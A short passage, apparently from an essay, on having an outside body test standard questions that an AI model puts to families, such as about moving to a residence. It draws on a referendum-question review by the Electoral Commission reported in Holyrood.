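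Independent testing takes much longer. According to the magazine Holyrood, the Commission wanted 12 weeks to assess the question for another Scottish referendum, and insisted on assessing even a question it had already reviewed. An assistant that needs an answer this afternoon can't wait that long. But many of its questions recur, so an outside body could test a standard question about moving to a residence, and the assistant could fill in only the facts of each case, such as the two risks. The assistant would still choose some of those facts, and a standard question would serve unusual families less well because it might have no place to mention the friend who already lives in the residence.
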